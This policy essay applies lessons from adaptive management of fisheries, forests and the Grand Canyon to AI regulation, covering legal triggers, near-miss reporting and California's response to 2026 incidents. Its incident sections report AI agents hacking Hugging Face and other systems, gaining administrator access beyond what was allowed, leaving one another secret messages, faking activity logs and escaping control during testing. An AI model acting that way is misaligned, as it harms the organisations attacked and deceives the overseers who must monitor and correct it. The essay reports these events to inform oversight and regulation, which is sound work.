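These numbers are invented, but the agency updates its real models the same way every year. It then picks the next season's rules from a few sets it wrote in advance.

The duck programme is passive adaptive management, because officials choose the season that looks best on current evidence and learn whatever it shows. Under active management, they would sometimes choose a different season to distinguish between the models faster. Active management usually teaches more, but the most informative action may be the most dangerous. Scientists argued for decades about whether fishing or ocean conditions caused Pacific halibut numbers to rise and fall. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*,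 writes that continuing to fish hard while the stock was falling would have settled the question, but agrees that this was too costly and risky.

### How often anyone has done it

Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, searched the scientific literature and found 1,336 articles that mentioned adaptive management. Only 61 claimed to carry it out, and they described 54 projects. Of these, 27 published any numbers and 13 compared the results with an explicit model. Most of the 13 lasted ten years or less. None of the projects was in a fishery, although Walters had developed many of his ideas in fisheries. The true number of projects is probably higher, because agencies may have run some without publishing them and another 58 articles described projects at the planning stage.

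Walters's own record is no better. By 1997 he had taken part in 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts. Seven led to large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. Elsewhere, agencies often kept refining computer models in the hope of avoiding a field test. He also blamed officials and scientists who protected their existing programmes, as well as conflicts among environmental goals. Restoring natural floods in the Everglades, for example, might harm a rare bird that does well under current management.

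In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters (2007) looked at more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, most of which had never reached an experiment. He attributed this mainly to a lack of money for monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to lead. All three problems could affect an AI law just as easily.

### Floods in the Grand Canyon

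Glen Canyon Dam, completed on the Colorado River in 1963, traps sand that used to build beaches downstream in the Grand Canyon. The dam's operators occasionally release a flood lasting several days to rebuild these beaches, which serve as campsites and wildlife habitat. The US Geological Survey's *High-Flow Experiments on the Colorado River* lists nine such floods between 1996 and 2023, each about half the size of a typical spring flood before the dam.

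The floods enlarged sandbars only temporarily. After the 2008 flood, nearly every sandbar that researchers measured had grown, according to *Sandbar response in Marble and Grand Canyons, Arizona*. But Arizona Geology's *Grand Canyon experiment* (2010) quotes the government's conclusion that the gains were "short lived", because the sandbars eroded once the dam resumed releasing water for power generation.

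Officials predicted in 1995 that gentler daily releases would let sand build up on the riverbed for years between floods, but they had misunderstood how the river moves sand. The experiments changed the policy on when to release floods, and operators now do so when tributaries have recently washed in enough new sand.

They taught much less about the humpback chub, an endangered fish. Chub did poorly in the 1990s, when the river was cold, whether trout were scarce or plentiful near the tributary where the chub breed. They did better from 2003 to 2009, when the reservoir was low and warmer water came through the dam. Trout, which eat young chub, were also scarce in those years, partly because crews were removing them. Researchers couldn't tell whether chub would do well in warmer water with many trout, because they had never seen that combination. The 2008 flood made the question more pressing,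 since young trout near the dam survived and grew better after it, according to *Grand Canyon National Park Resources Benefit from 2008 High-Flow Experiment*.

*Surprise and Opportunity for Learning in Grand Canyon* (Melis, Walters and Korman, 2015) reports that about half of the 1995 predictions were correct and that none of the experiments gave managers an unambiguous answer. It still counts the surprises as scientific successes. That is partly fair, since the sand finding was a surprise, but Melis worked for the centre that does the monitoring. Acting on a finding is also hard. *Making the Connection from Monitoring and Evaluation to Adjustment*, by Kubly and Knowles, who were officials at the agency that runs the dam, describes particular difficulty where a result conflicted with what participants valued or where a change would burden some of them much more than others.

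Operators could at least abandon the trials cheaply. If a flood did harm, they could decline to repeat it, and the main cost was lost electricity.

### Experimental forests in the Pacific Northwest

In 1994 the US government adopted the Northwest Forest Plan for about 24 million acres of federal land, after lawsuits over the northern spotted owl had stopped most logging there. The plan protected most of the remaining old forest and set aside ten "adaptive management areas", totaling about 1.5 million acres, where foresters could test other ways of logging and protecting streams.

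Few of these tests took place. The plan's standard protections also largely applied inside the experimental areas, and foresters had to survey for hundreds of little-known species before cutting. Wildlife officials had little to gain from approving an exception that might go wrong, and the money soon ran short. The areas show what can happen when an agency labels land as experimental without deciding which rules an experiment may relax.

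Monitoring across the whole region was more useful. Planners assumed that protecting old forest would save the spotted owl, but its numbers kept falling. One reason was the barred owl, a larger species from eastern North America that had moved in and was displacing it. Government scientists then ran an experiment in five areas, removing barred owls from some parts and leaving them in others. By 2021 they could report that spotted owl numbers had roughly stabilised where they removed barred owls and had fallen by about 12% a year where they did not. In 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot as many as 450,000 barred owls over 30 years. The experiment's result was clear, but the spotted owl had been declining for decades by then, and it is not certain that the result came in time.

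### The collapse of northern cod

Canada took control of most of the cod grounds off Newfoundland and Labrador in 1977 and set a catch limit each year, aiming to take about a fifth of the fish. Officials adjusted the limit as new estimates came in but ran no experiment, so this was at best a loose kind of passive adaptive management.

The estimates relied partly on how much trawlers caught per hour. Cod gather in dense shoals, and crews were getting better at finding them, so trawlers' catches held up while the stock shrank. Walters warns that catch rates tend to overstate how many fish there are, and that collecting other data alongside them doesn't remove the error. In the mid-1980s, though, fishermen who worked close to shore complained that they were catching fewer and smaller cod.

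In 1989 government scientists concluded that they had greatly overestimated the stock. The official target implied a catch of about 125,000 tonnes that year, but the government allowed 235,000, largely to protect jobs. In July 1992 it closed the fishery, at first for two years, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. The closure lasted until 2024, apart from small inshore fisheries, and the first catch limit afterwards was 18,000 tonnes.

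Scientists still disagree about how much cold water and a shortage of the small fish that cod eat contributed to the collapse. But officials knew about the overfishing three years before the closure, and no rule required them to act on the evidence.

### Why a stock can look stable before it collapses

A simple model shows how little warning there may be. Suppose a fish stock of *N* thousand tonnes grows each year by:

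0.4 × *N* × (1 − *N*/1,000)

A small fish stock grows slowly because it has few parents, and a large one grows slowly because the fish compete for food. A stock of 600 grows by 96 a year, so a fleet can catch 96 a year indefinitely. Now suppose the government raises the limit to 110.

| Year | Stock | Loss over the next year | Largest catch the stock can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 14 | 96 |
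| 10 | 487 | 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 368 | 17 | 93 |
| 25 | 258 | 33 | 77 |
| 28 | 135 | 63 | 47 |
| 30 | 0 | | |

The yearly loss shrinks for the first ten years, so a manager could reasonably think that the stock was settling at a new level. The stock loses 232 in the first 20 years and the remaining 368 in the next ten. The catch stays at 110 a year until the very end, so the fleet sees no change.

If the government went back to a limit of 96 by year 17, the stock would recover. From year 18, when the stock is below 400, the same limit would only delay its disappearance. Ecologists call a level like this a threshold, beyond which a system moves to a different state instead of returning to the old one. By year 28, the government would have to cut the catch below 47 for the stock to recover, which is less than half of what the stock once supported.

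In real ecosystems, a collapse often also changes the surroundings, which makes recovery harder. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost most of its underwater plants when phosphorus, a nutrient in sewage, rose above about 0.15 milligrams per litre. The plants had kept the water clear by holding the mud in place. Without them the water stayed murky, and new plants got too little light. They returned only after phosphorus had fallen below about 0.10, so cleaning the lake to the level it had tolerated just before the collapse would have done little good. Nobody could have known either threshold in advance.

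### Margins, triggers and limits

One precaution is to stay well away from any possible threshold. In the fish model, a catch of 96 leaves a gap of 200 between the stable stock of 600 and the danger point of 400. Cutting the catch by a sixth, to 80, raises the stable stock to 724 and lowers the danger point to 276, which more than doubles the gap to 447.

Another is a trigger, a measurement that sets off a particular action which officials agreed on beforehand. The United States sets the yearly catch of Pacific sardines with a formula:

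catch = (estimated stock − 150,000 tonnes) × allowed share × 0.87

The 0.87 is the part of the stock assumed to be in American waters. With a stock of 400,000 tonnes and an allowed share of 15%, the fleet can catch about 32,600 tonnes. At 150,000 tonnes, it can catch nothing. When the estimate fell below that level in 2015, regulators closed the main fishery, and it stayed closed for at least ten years. The trigger did not bring the sardines back, since their numbers also depend on ocean conditions. But regulators did not have to decide in the middle of a crisis whether sardines mattered more than jobs, as Canada's ministers did in 1989. A trigger still depends on a sound measurement, and a cod trigger based on the trawlers' catch rates would have gone off much too late.

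Managers can also limit a trial to a small area, as with the barred owls. This contains the harm but can hide the effect. Walters and a colleague proposed lighter fishing throughout Canada's Fraser River to see whether sockeye salmon would recover. Officials offered to test this at one or a few spawning sites, but Walters objected that salmon might recolonise empty streams only if numbers rose across the whole river. In the early 1950s a few thousand pink salmon, a related species, returned to one stream in the upper river, and by the late 1980s several million were spawning there and in neighbouring streams. A small trial could likewise miss a harmful effect that appears only at a larger scale.

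Finally, some limits are not open to experiment. American federal agencies may not take an action that is likely to jeopardise an endangered species, however much they might learn from it. This rule restricts what managers can learn, but an extinct species can't be brought back.

### Adaptive management in court

American agencies often promise to adapt without saying how. Ruhl and Fischman (2010), in *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, call this "a/m-lite" and say it resembles improvised contingency planning more than learning. One of their examples is a 2008 federal rule on wetlands. A developer who destroys a wetland may have to create or restore another, and must have an adaptive management plan in case the new one fails. But the rule leaves a local official to decide what to do then, after talking to the developer.

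Critics suspect agencies like this vagueness because it lets them approve a project now and put off the binding limits. Houck (2010), in *Nature or Nuture*, describes the legal scholar Bruce Pardy's view that adaptive management without legal constraints can become whatever an agency wants. Ruhl thinks managers need room to adjust because nobody can design a perfect plan for an ecosystem at the start. Both concerns are reasonable, and judges have tried to accommodate them.

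Ruhl and Fischman found that courts often welcomed the theory of adaptive management but were disappointed by the practice. Plans covering large areas did better in court than those for single sites. Even a careful procedure for adjusting a plan later could not replace evidence that the plan met the legal standard. EDF's 2018 memo, *Case Law Review of AM and NEPA*, finds that courts tend to uphold plans that specify the monitoring and the thresholds for considering action.

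A threshold can be useless if nobody has to act when it is crossed, as a 2007 case in California shows. Federal officials had to protect the delta smelt, a small threatened fish, from pumps that send river water to farms and cities. Their plan listed warning signs, such as the number of smelt dying at the pumps. If one appeared, a group of experts would meet and might recommend less pumping, but nobody had to follow the recommendation. The judge rejected the plan. In 2010, a federal appeals court upheld a plan for a Wyoming gas field that set goals for protecting wildlife and committed the agency to monitoring.

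### What carries over to AI rules

The easiest lesson for AI legislators to apply is to write down rival predictions before the evidence arrives. Before Illinois's first audits in 2028, for instance, supporters and opponents could each say how many undisclosed departures from safety frameworks they expect auditors to find. Neither side could then claim, whatever the result, to have expected it all along.

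The duck and owl programmes had advantages that AI regulators lack. The owl scientists could compare areas with and without removals, but AI jurisdictions all regulate much the same few developers. The Grand Canyon is a closer parallel, because there is only one river and many things change at once. Nine floods over 27 years produced a useful rule about sand but much less certainty about fish. Lee (*Appraising Adaptive Management*, 1999) warns that learning in the field may not make prediction or control possible in time, and AI regulators have less time than river managers.

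Mallards also breed much as they did in 1995, so thirty years of surveys all help answer the same question. A new AI model, however, may have abilities that no earlier one had. The Grand Canyon models were least reliable when researchers used them to predict conditions that nobody had observed, and AI regulators must make that kind of prediction with every major release.

Unlike a sandbar, an AI developer can change its behaviour to satisfy a regulator, for example by rewording its safety framework or training its models to pass the required test. Environmental regulators have met this problem too, because they also regulate people. Estimates of cod stocks went wrong partly because they relied on data from the fishing industry, which kept getting better at finding the remaining fish. Canada's research surveys provided an independent check on those estimates, and government testing of AI models,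 such as that by Britain's AI Security Institute, can provide one on developers' reports about themselves.

Triggers fixed in advance are probably the most useful thing to borrow. Developers can rewrite the danger thresholds in their own frameworks, as Google DeepMind did, but they could not rewrite a legal trigger. The law could require outside testers to measure a particular ability and specify the consequence of crossing the threshold. For example, a developer whose model broke into a well-defended simulated network in more than one run in ten might have to keep the weights private for six months while software companies fixed the weaknesses the model had found. As the smelt case shows, a trigger that led only to a meeting would add little.

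The hard part is deciding where to set the trigger. Sardine regulators can measure a stock once a year because it seldom collapses between surveys, whereas a model can gain a dangerous ability between one test and the next. An AI trigger would therefore need frequent tests during training and a wide safety margin, which would sometimes hold back a harmless model. That is usually better than missing a dangerous one, but regulators would have to check how often harmless models were held back, or developers would have good reason to ask legislators to remove the trigger.

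## Using near misses and minor harms to test rules early

A legal trigger for dangerous AI models would help only if people responded properly to it. Somebody would have to notice the warning, tell an official who understood it, and stop the model in time. Legislators can write each step into a law, but they can't know whether the steps work until people carry them out, and it would be far better to find that out before a catastrophe.

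Small incidents let states rehearse while failures are still recoverable. A small incident involves many of the same people and systems as a large one, including the company's monitoring, the reporting form, the official on duty and the staff who can switch a model off. If it shows that reports go to an inbox nobody reads, the state can easily fix this. Electricity companies in North America have likewise rehearsed their response to an attack on the grid every two years since 2011, in an exercise called GridEx.

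Suppose a response to an incident has five steps and each works 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, all five work 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If drills halved each step's failure rate, all five would work 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Small incidents also expose faults quickly. A step that fails 10% of the time has an 88% chance of failing at least once in twenty incidents (1 − 0.9²⁰). Researchers would need hundreds of years of company records to measure the risk of a catastrophe, but they could find a broken reporting channel within months.

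### Near misses in aviation and nuclear power

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots had good reason not to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which can't punish them, has collected the reports since 1976. NASA removes the names and warns the industry about hazards. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent in more than two million reports.

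These reports are voluntary, so they can show that a mistake happens but not how often. American airlines and regulators later combined such reports with flight data and accident investigations. They estimated that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, although better aircraft and instruments must account for some of the drop.

The nuclear industry also missed a warning. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut off the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, so it was not damaged. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake could be much worse at full power, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They made a similar mistake in March 1979, and part of the reactor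 core melted.

In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends teams, including engineers from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant about every two years. Company heads hear the grades in private. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. Government rules also became stricter after the accident, so the inspections don't account for all of the decline.

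Peer pressure also had limits. For years, the institute warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management. Change came only after the government's nuclear regulator learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down in 1987. AI developers would probably be harder to organise because they compete for customers, which few American electricity companies did at the time. But they have a similar reason to care about one another's mistakes, since one company's disaster could bring strict rules for all of them.

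### The agent incidents of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. METR later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reported. OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored the agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

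Other incidents came to light afterwards. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's agents got into software databases, websites and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. Some allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic waited until the end of July to disclose that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

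Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that companies often disclosed these breakouts weeks or months late, and that some became known only because independent researchers found them. The state says OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, that is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Some of those losses of control may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot tell.

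These incidents provided the kind of early test that the argument calls for, although nobody planned them. They first tested the developers' monitoring, which performed badly. The organisation under attack disclosed the breach before the developer knew its own models were involved.

### Who had to be told

| Jurisdiction | Duty to report in July 2026 | Whether it covered the Hugging Face attack |
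|---|---|---|
| California | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No, according to the Office of Emergency Services |
| New York and Illinois | None until January 2027, then 72 hours | No, and the definition matches California's |
| European Union | Developers report serious incidents, and the Code of Practice allows five days for serious security breaches | Unclear, because at least one of the models was still in research |
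| United Kingdom | None on AI developers | No |
| China | Operators of attacked networks report serious incidents, usually within four hours | Only if a network in China had been attacked |

California's answer depended on SB 53's clause about models that deceive their developer. Faking activity logs seems to be that kind of deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not trying to provoke deception. But the clause also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk, and an attack on a company that hosts software doesn't clearly cause one.

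State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill's text partly supports him because it required only an increased risk of critical harm.

AGORA's copy of SB 53 shows that the law also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. But the Office of Emergency Services is required to review only developers' reports and may ignore the others. In July, Hugging Face knew about the breach before the developer knew its cause, so an early report was more likely to come from Hugging Face, and the office could have ignored it.

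A shorter reporting deadline would not fix this. If SB 53 had covered the attack, OpenAI's report would have been due about 4 August, or on 22 July with a 48-hour deadline. Under either deadline, the discovery would still have come on 20 July, about a week after the attack ended. To bring discovery forward, the state would have to require better monitoring or give more weight to reports from victims.

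### California's response

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reported that he wanted proposals for outside safety evaluators, independent checks on developers' frameworks and a way to shut models down in an emergency. He also asked how to widen incident reporting to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Some of these ideas were in the bill he vetoed two years earlier.

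Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that legislators questioned AI company executives and experts at an October hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards. CalMatters reported that METR employee Rif Saurous told a state Senate hearing that month that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies that hire them.

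Newsom released the agencies' recommendations on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, rather than each company setting its own. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and release. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

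CalMatters listed several further proposals that respond to weaknesses the first year had exposed:

- The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and the duty would cover more kinds of incident.
- The state would license auditors and might choose which auditor evaluates which company.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
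- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

Under the proposals, officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reported that an order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its guidance.

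The plan would also have independent bodies regularly test each company's shutdown procedures, including whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The procedures would have to cover stopping training runs, disabling agents and working with cloud providers. The state would step in only if the developer couldn't or wouldn't act.

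A mistaken shutdown order would be a recoverable error. Customers would lose a service for hours or days, which could be serious for a hospital that relied on it, but the developer would still have the model and could switch it back on. The power to cap self-improvement is harder to judge. A cap set too low could slow safety research as well as dangerous work, and nobody has shown how to use a company's computing records to tell the two apart.

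None of this is law yet. State legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December, when they can introduce new bills. Nobody seems to have published one by the start of the month. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who worked on the 2025 expert report, welcomed the new report's work on independent evaluation.

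California seems to have learned quickly from trying out its law. The law took effect in January, a serious incident in July fell outside it, and by November the governor had proposals to close the gap. But the law had not required anyone to report the incident to the state, so the state learned mostly from the failure of its reporting channel.

### Punishing a company for what it reports

The Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI is the first by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters. The state wants a court to order safer testing and make the company pay for its violations.

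The suit draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, among other evidence. In September the company had adopted a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". Other developers may now conclude that openness is legally dangerous and disclose as little as they can. The FAA had this problem with pilots, so it had NASA collect the reports instead.

That objection has some force but doesn't excuse everything. The aviation rule protects people who report accidental mistakes within ten days, and many of the AI disclosures came weeks or months after the event. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. California could promise not to use a prompt and complete near-miss report as evidence against the company that filed it, while still allowing prosecution over late or misleading reports. It could also let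 individual engineers report in confidence, as in aviation, since they may notice a problem before their managers are willing to call it an incident.

### What mild failures cannot teach

Regulators may learn little about future models from rehearsals with today's. The agents in July ran on machines that OpenAI could switch off. A more capable model might hide its actions better or keep running on other machines, so a perfect record of shutdown drills could be misleading. Incident records also include only failures that somebody detected, so the best-hidden ones are missing.

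But some of the lessons should last, because whether an official has the authority to act at night, or a cloud provider knows whom to call, depends on people and contracts and little on the model's abilities. Drills are therefore better at testing the human side of a shutdown than at showing that a model won't resist one. A failed drill with a weak model is strong evidence that the drill would also fail with a powerful one, but a successful drill is much weaker evidence that it would succeed.

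Weak rules can mislead legislators in a similar way. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a second company that adapts it into a product. The developer first brings the model to a safety level *β*₀, and the second company, the app maker, raises it to *β*₁. Each pays a cost that rises with the square of the safety it adds. In a simple version, the product earns revenue equal to *β*₁, and if the companies split that equally, their profits are:

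developer: ½*β*₁ − *β*₀²

app maker: ½*β*₁ − (*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

With no rules, the developer and the app maker each add 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.5. If the law requires the app maker's product to reach at least 0.4, the developer can skip safety work entirely, because the app maker must reach 0.4 alone or leave the market. The developer earns 0.20 instead of 0.19, and the final product is less safe than it would be without the law. The table shows the effects of other minimums.

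| Minimum for the developer | Minimum for the app maker | Safety the developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | App maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A state that tried a minimum of 0.3 would conclude that safety rules do nothing, and one that tried 0.4 would conclude that they do harm. Both would be wrong about the stricter rules. In the last row, which uses Laufer and colleagues' own example, both companies are better off than with no law. Each would like the other to invest more in safety but can't trust it to do so without the law. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

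In this version of the model, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum safety standard on the app maker alone lowers safety however the two companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The result is relevant to proposals that would let states regulate how people use models but not how companies develop them. Under such a law, states could write only the kind of rule that can backfire, although strong federal duties on developers would reduce the danger. The result doesn't apply directly to SB 53 and similar laws, because they regulate the developer. The model also treats safety as one number that customers will pay for, which is a poor description of catastrophic risk.

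Repeated mild incidents can also make people complacent. In experiments published in 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive on, even though everyone had the same information about the chance of damage. NASA made a similar mistake with the space shuttle. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on most of the flights for which NASA had pictures, and engineers came to see this as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of *Columbia*, which broke apart on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

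Even in aviation, which has a reporting system, regulators have ignored near misses. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times in a little over three years, and very close 85 times. The FAA had the data but had not acted on the pattern. Somebody needs to have a duty to look for patterns in near-miss records, and there needs to be a rule for what happens when the count gets too high.

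So far the AI incidents have had the opposite effect on politicians, and Newsom's change of mind is the clearest example. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks the Hugging Face attack was one of the two events that did most to build support for action in Congress. But he guesses that Congress would need something at least as shocking to override a presidential veto. If that is right, further incidents of the same size may have little effect, and after eighty of them people could start to see them as normal.

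Wiblin wants people to draft good laws now because he expects a severe incident to draw angry voters and legislators who know little about AI into the debate. He is campaigning for stronger rules, but his advice would also be useful to someone who wanted weaker ones, since legislators in a hurry are unlikely to write narrow laws.

### How long failures will stay recoverable

Some people think the time when we can learn from minor harms is already ending. In their November report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and serious as models improve. Wiblin cites growing evidence, including a new METR report, that companies could fully automate AI research as early as 2027. If they did, models might improve much faster than legislators could respond.

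The evidence from 2026 is less clear. None of the known agent incidents seems to have killed anyone, and the companies could shut down the agents involved. But nobody can make exposed health records secret again, and a developer that takes weeks to notice a breakout is relying on luck to keep it small. A kind of failure stops being recoverable once the harm can spread faster than anyone detects it. Attacks like the one in July already look close to that point.

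The spread of open models may matter even more. A shutdown order works on computers that a developer or its cloud provider controls, but according to Al Bayan, California acknowledges in its plan that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months. Counting from July, that gap would let anyone download models with abilities like those of OpenAI's agents between November 2026 and February 2027. It will probably take longer, because the estimates of the gap compare released models and at least one of the July models was still in research. Once such models are available, the state could order OpenAI to stop its agents and still have no way to stop a similar attack by someone else's.

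California's legislative calendar is slow by comparison. A bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to bring it into force immediately. But the state doesn't need a new law to hold a drill. The Office of Emergency Services already runs exercises for earthquakes and wildfires. It could ask each large developer to report an imaginary incident and take a test model offline, and it could time each step. Companies could refuse, but most of them have said since July that they want stronger safeguards, and the exercise would take only an afternoon.
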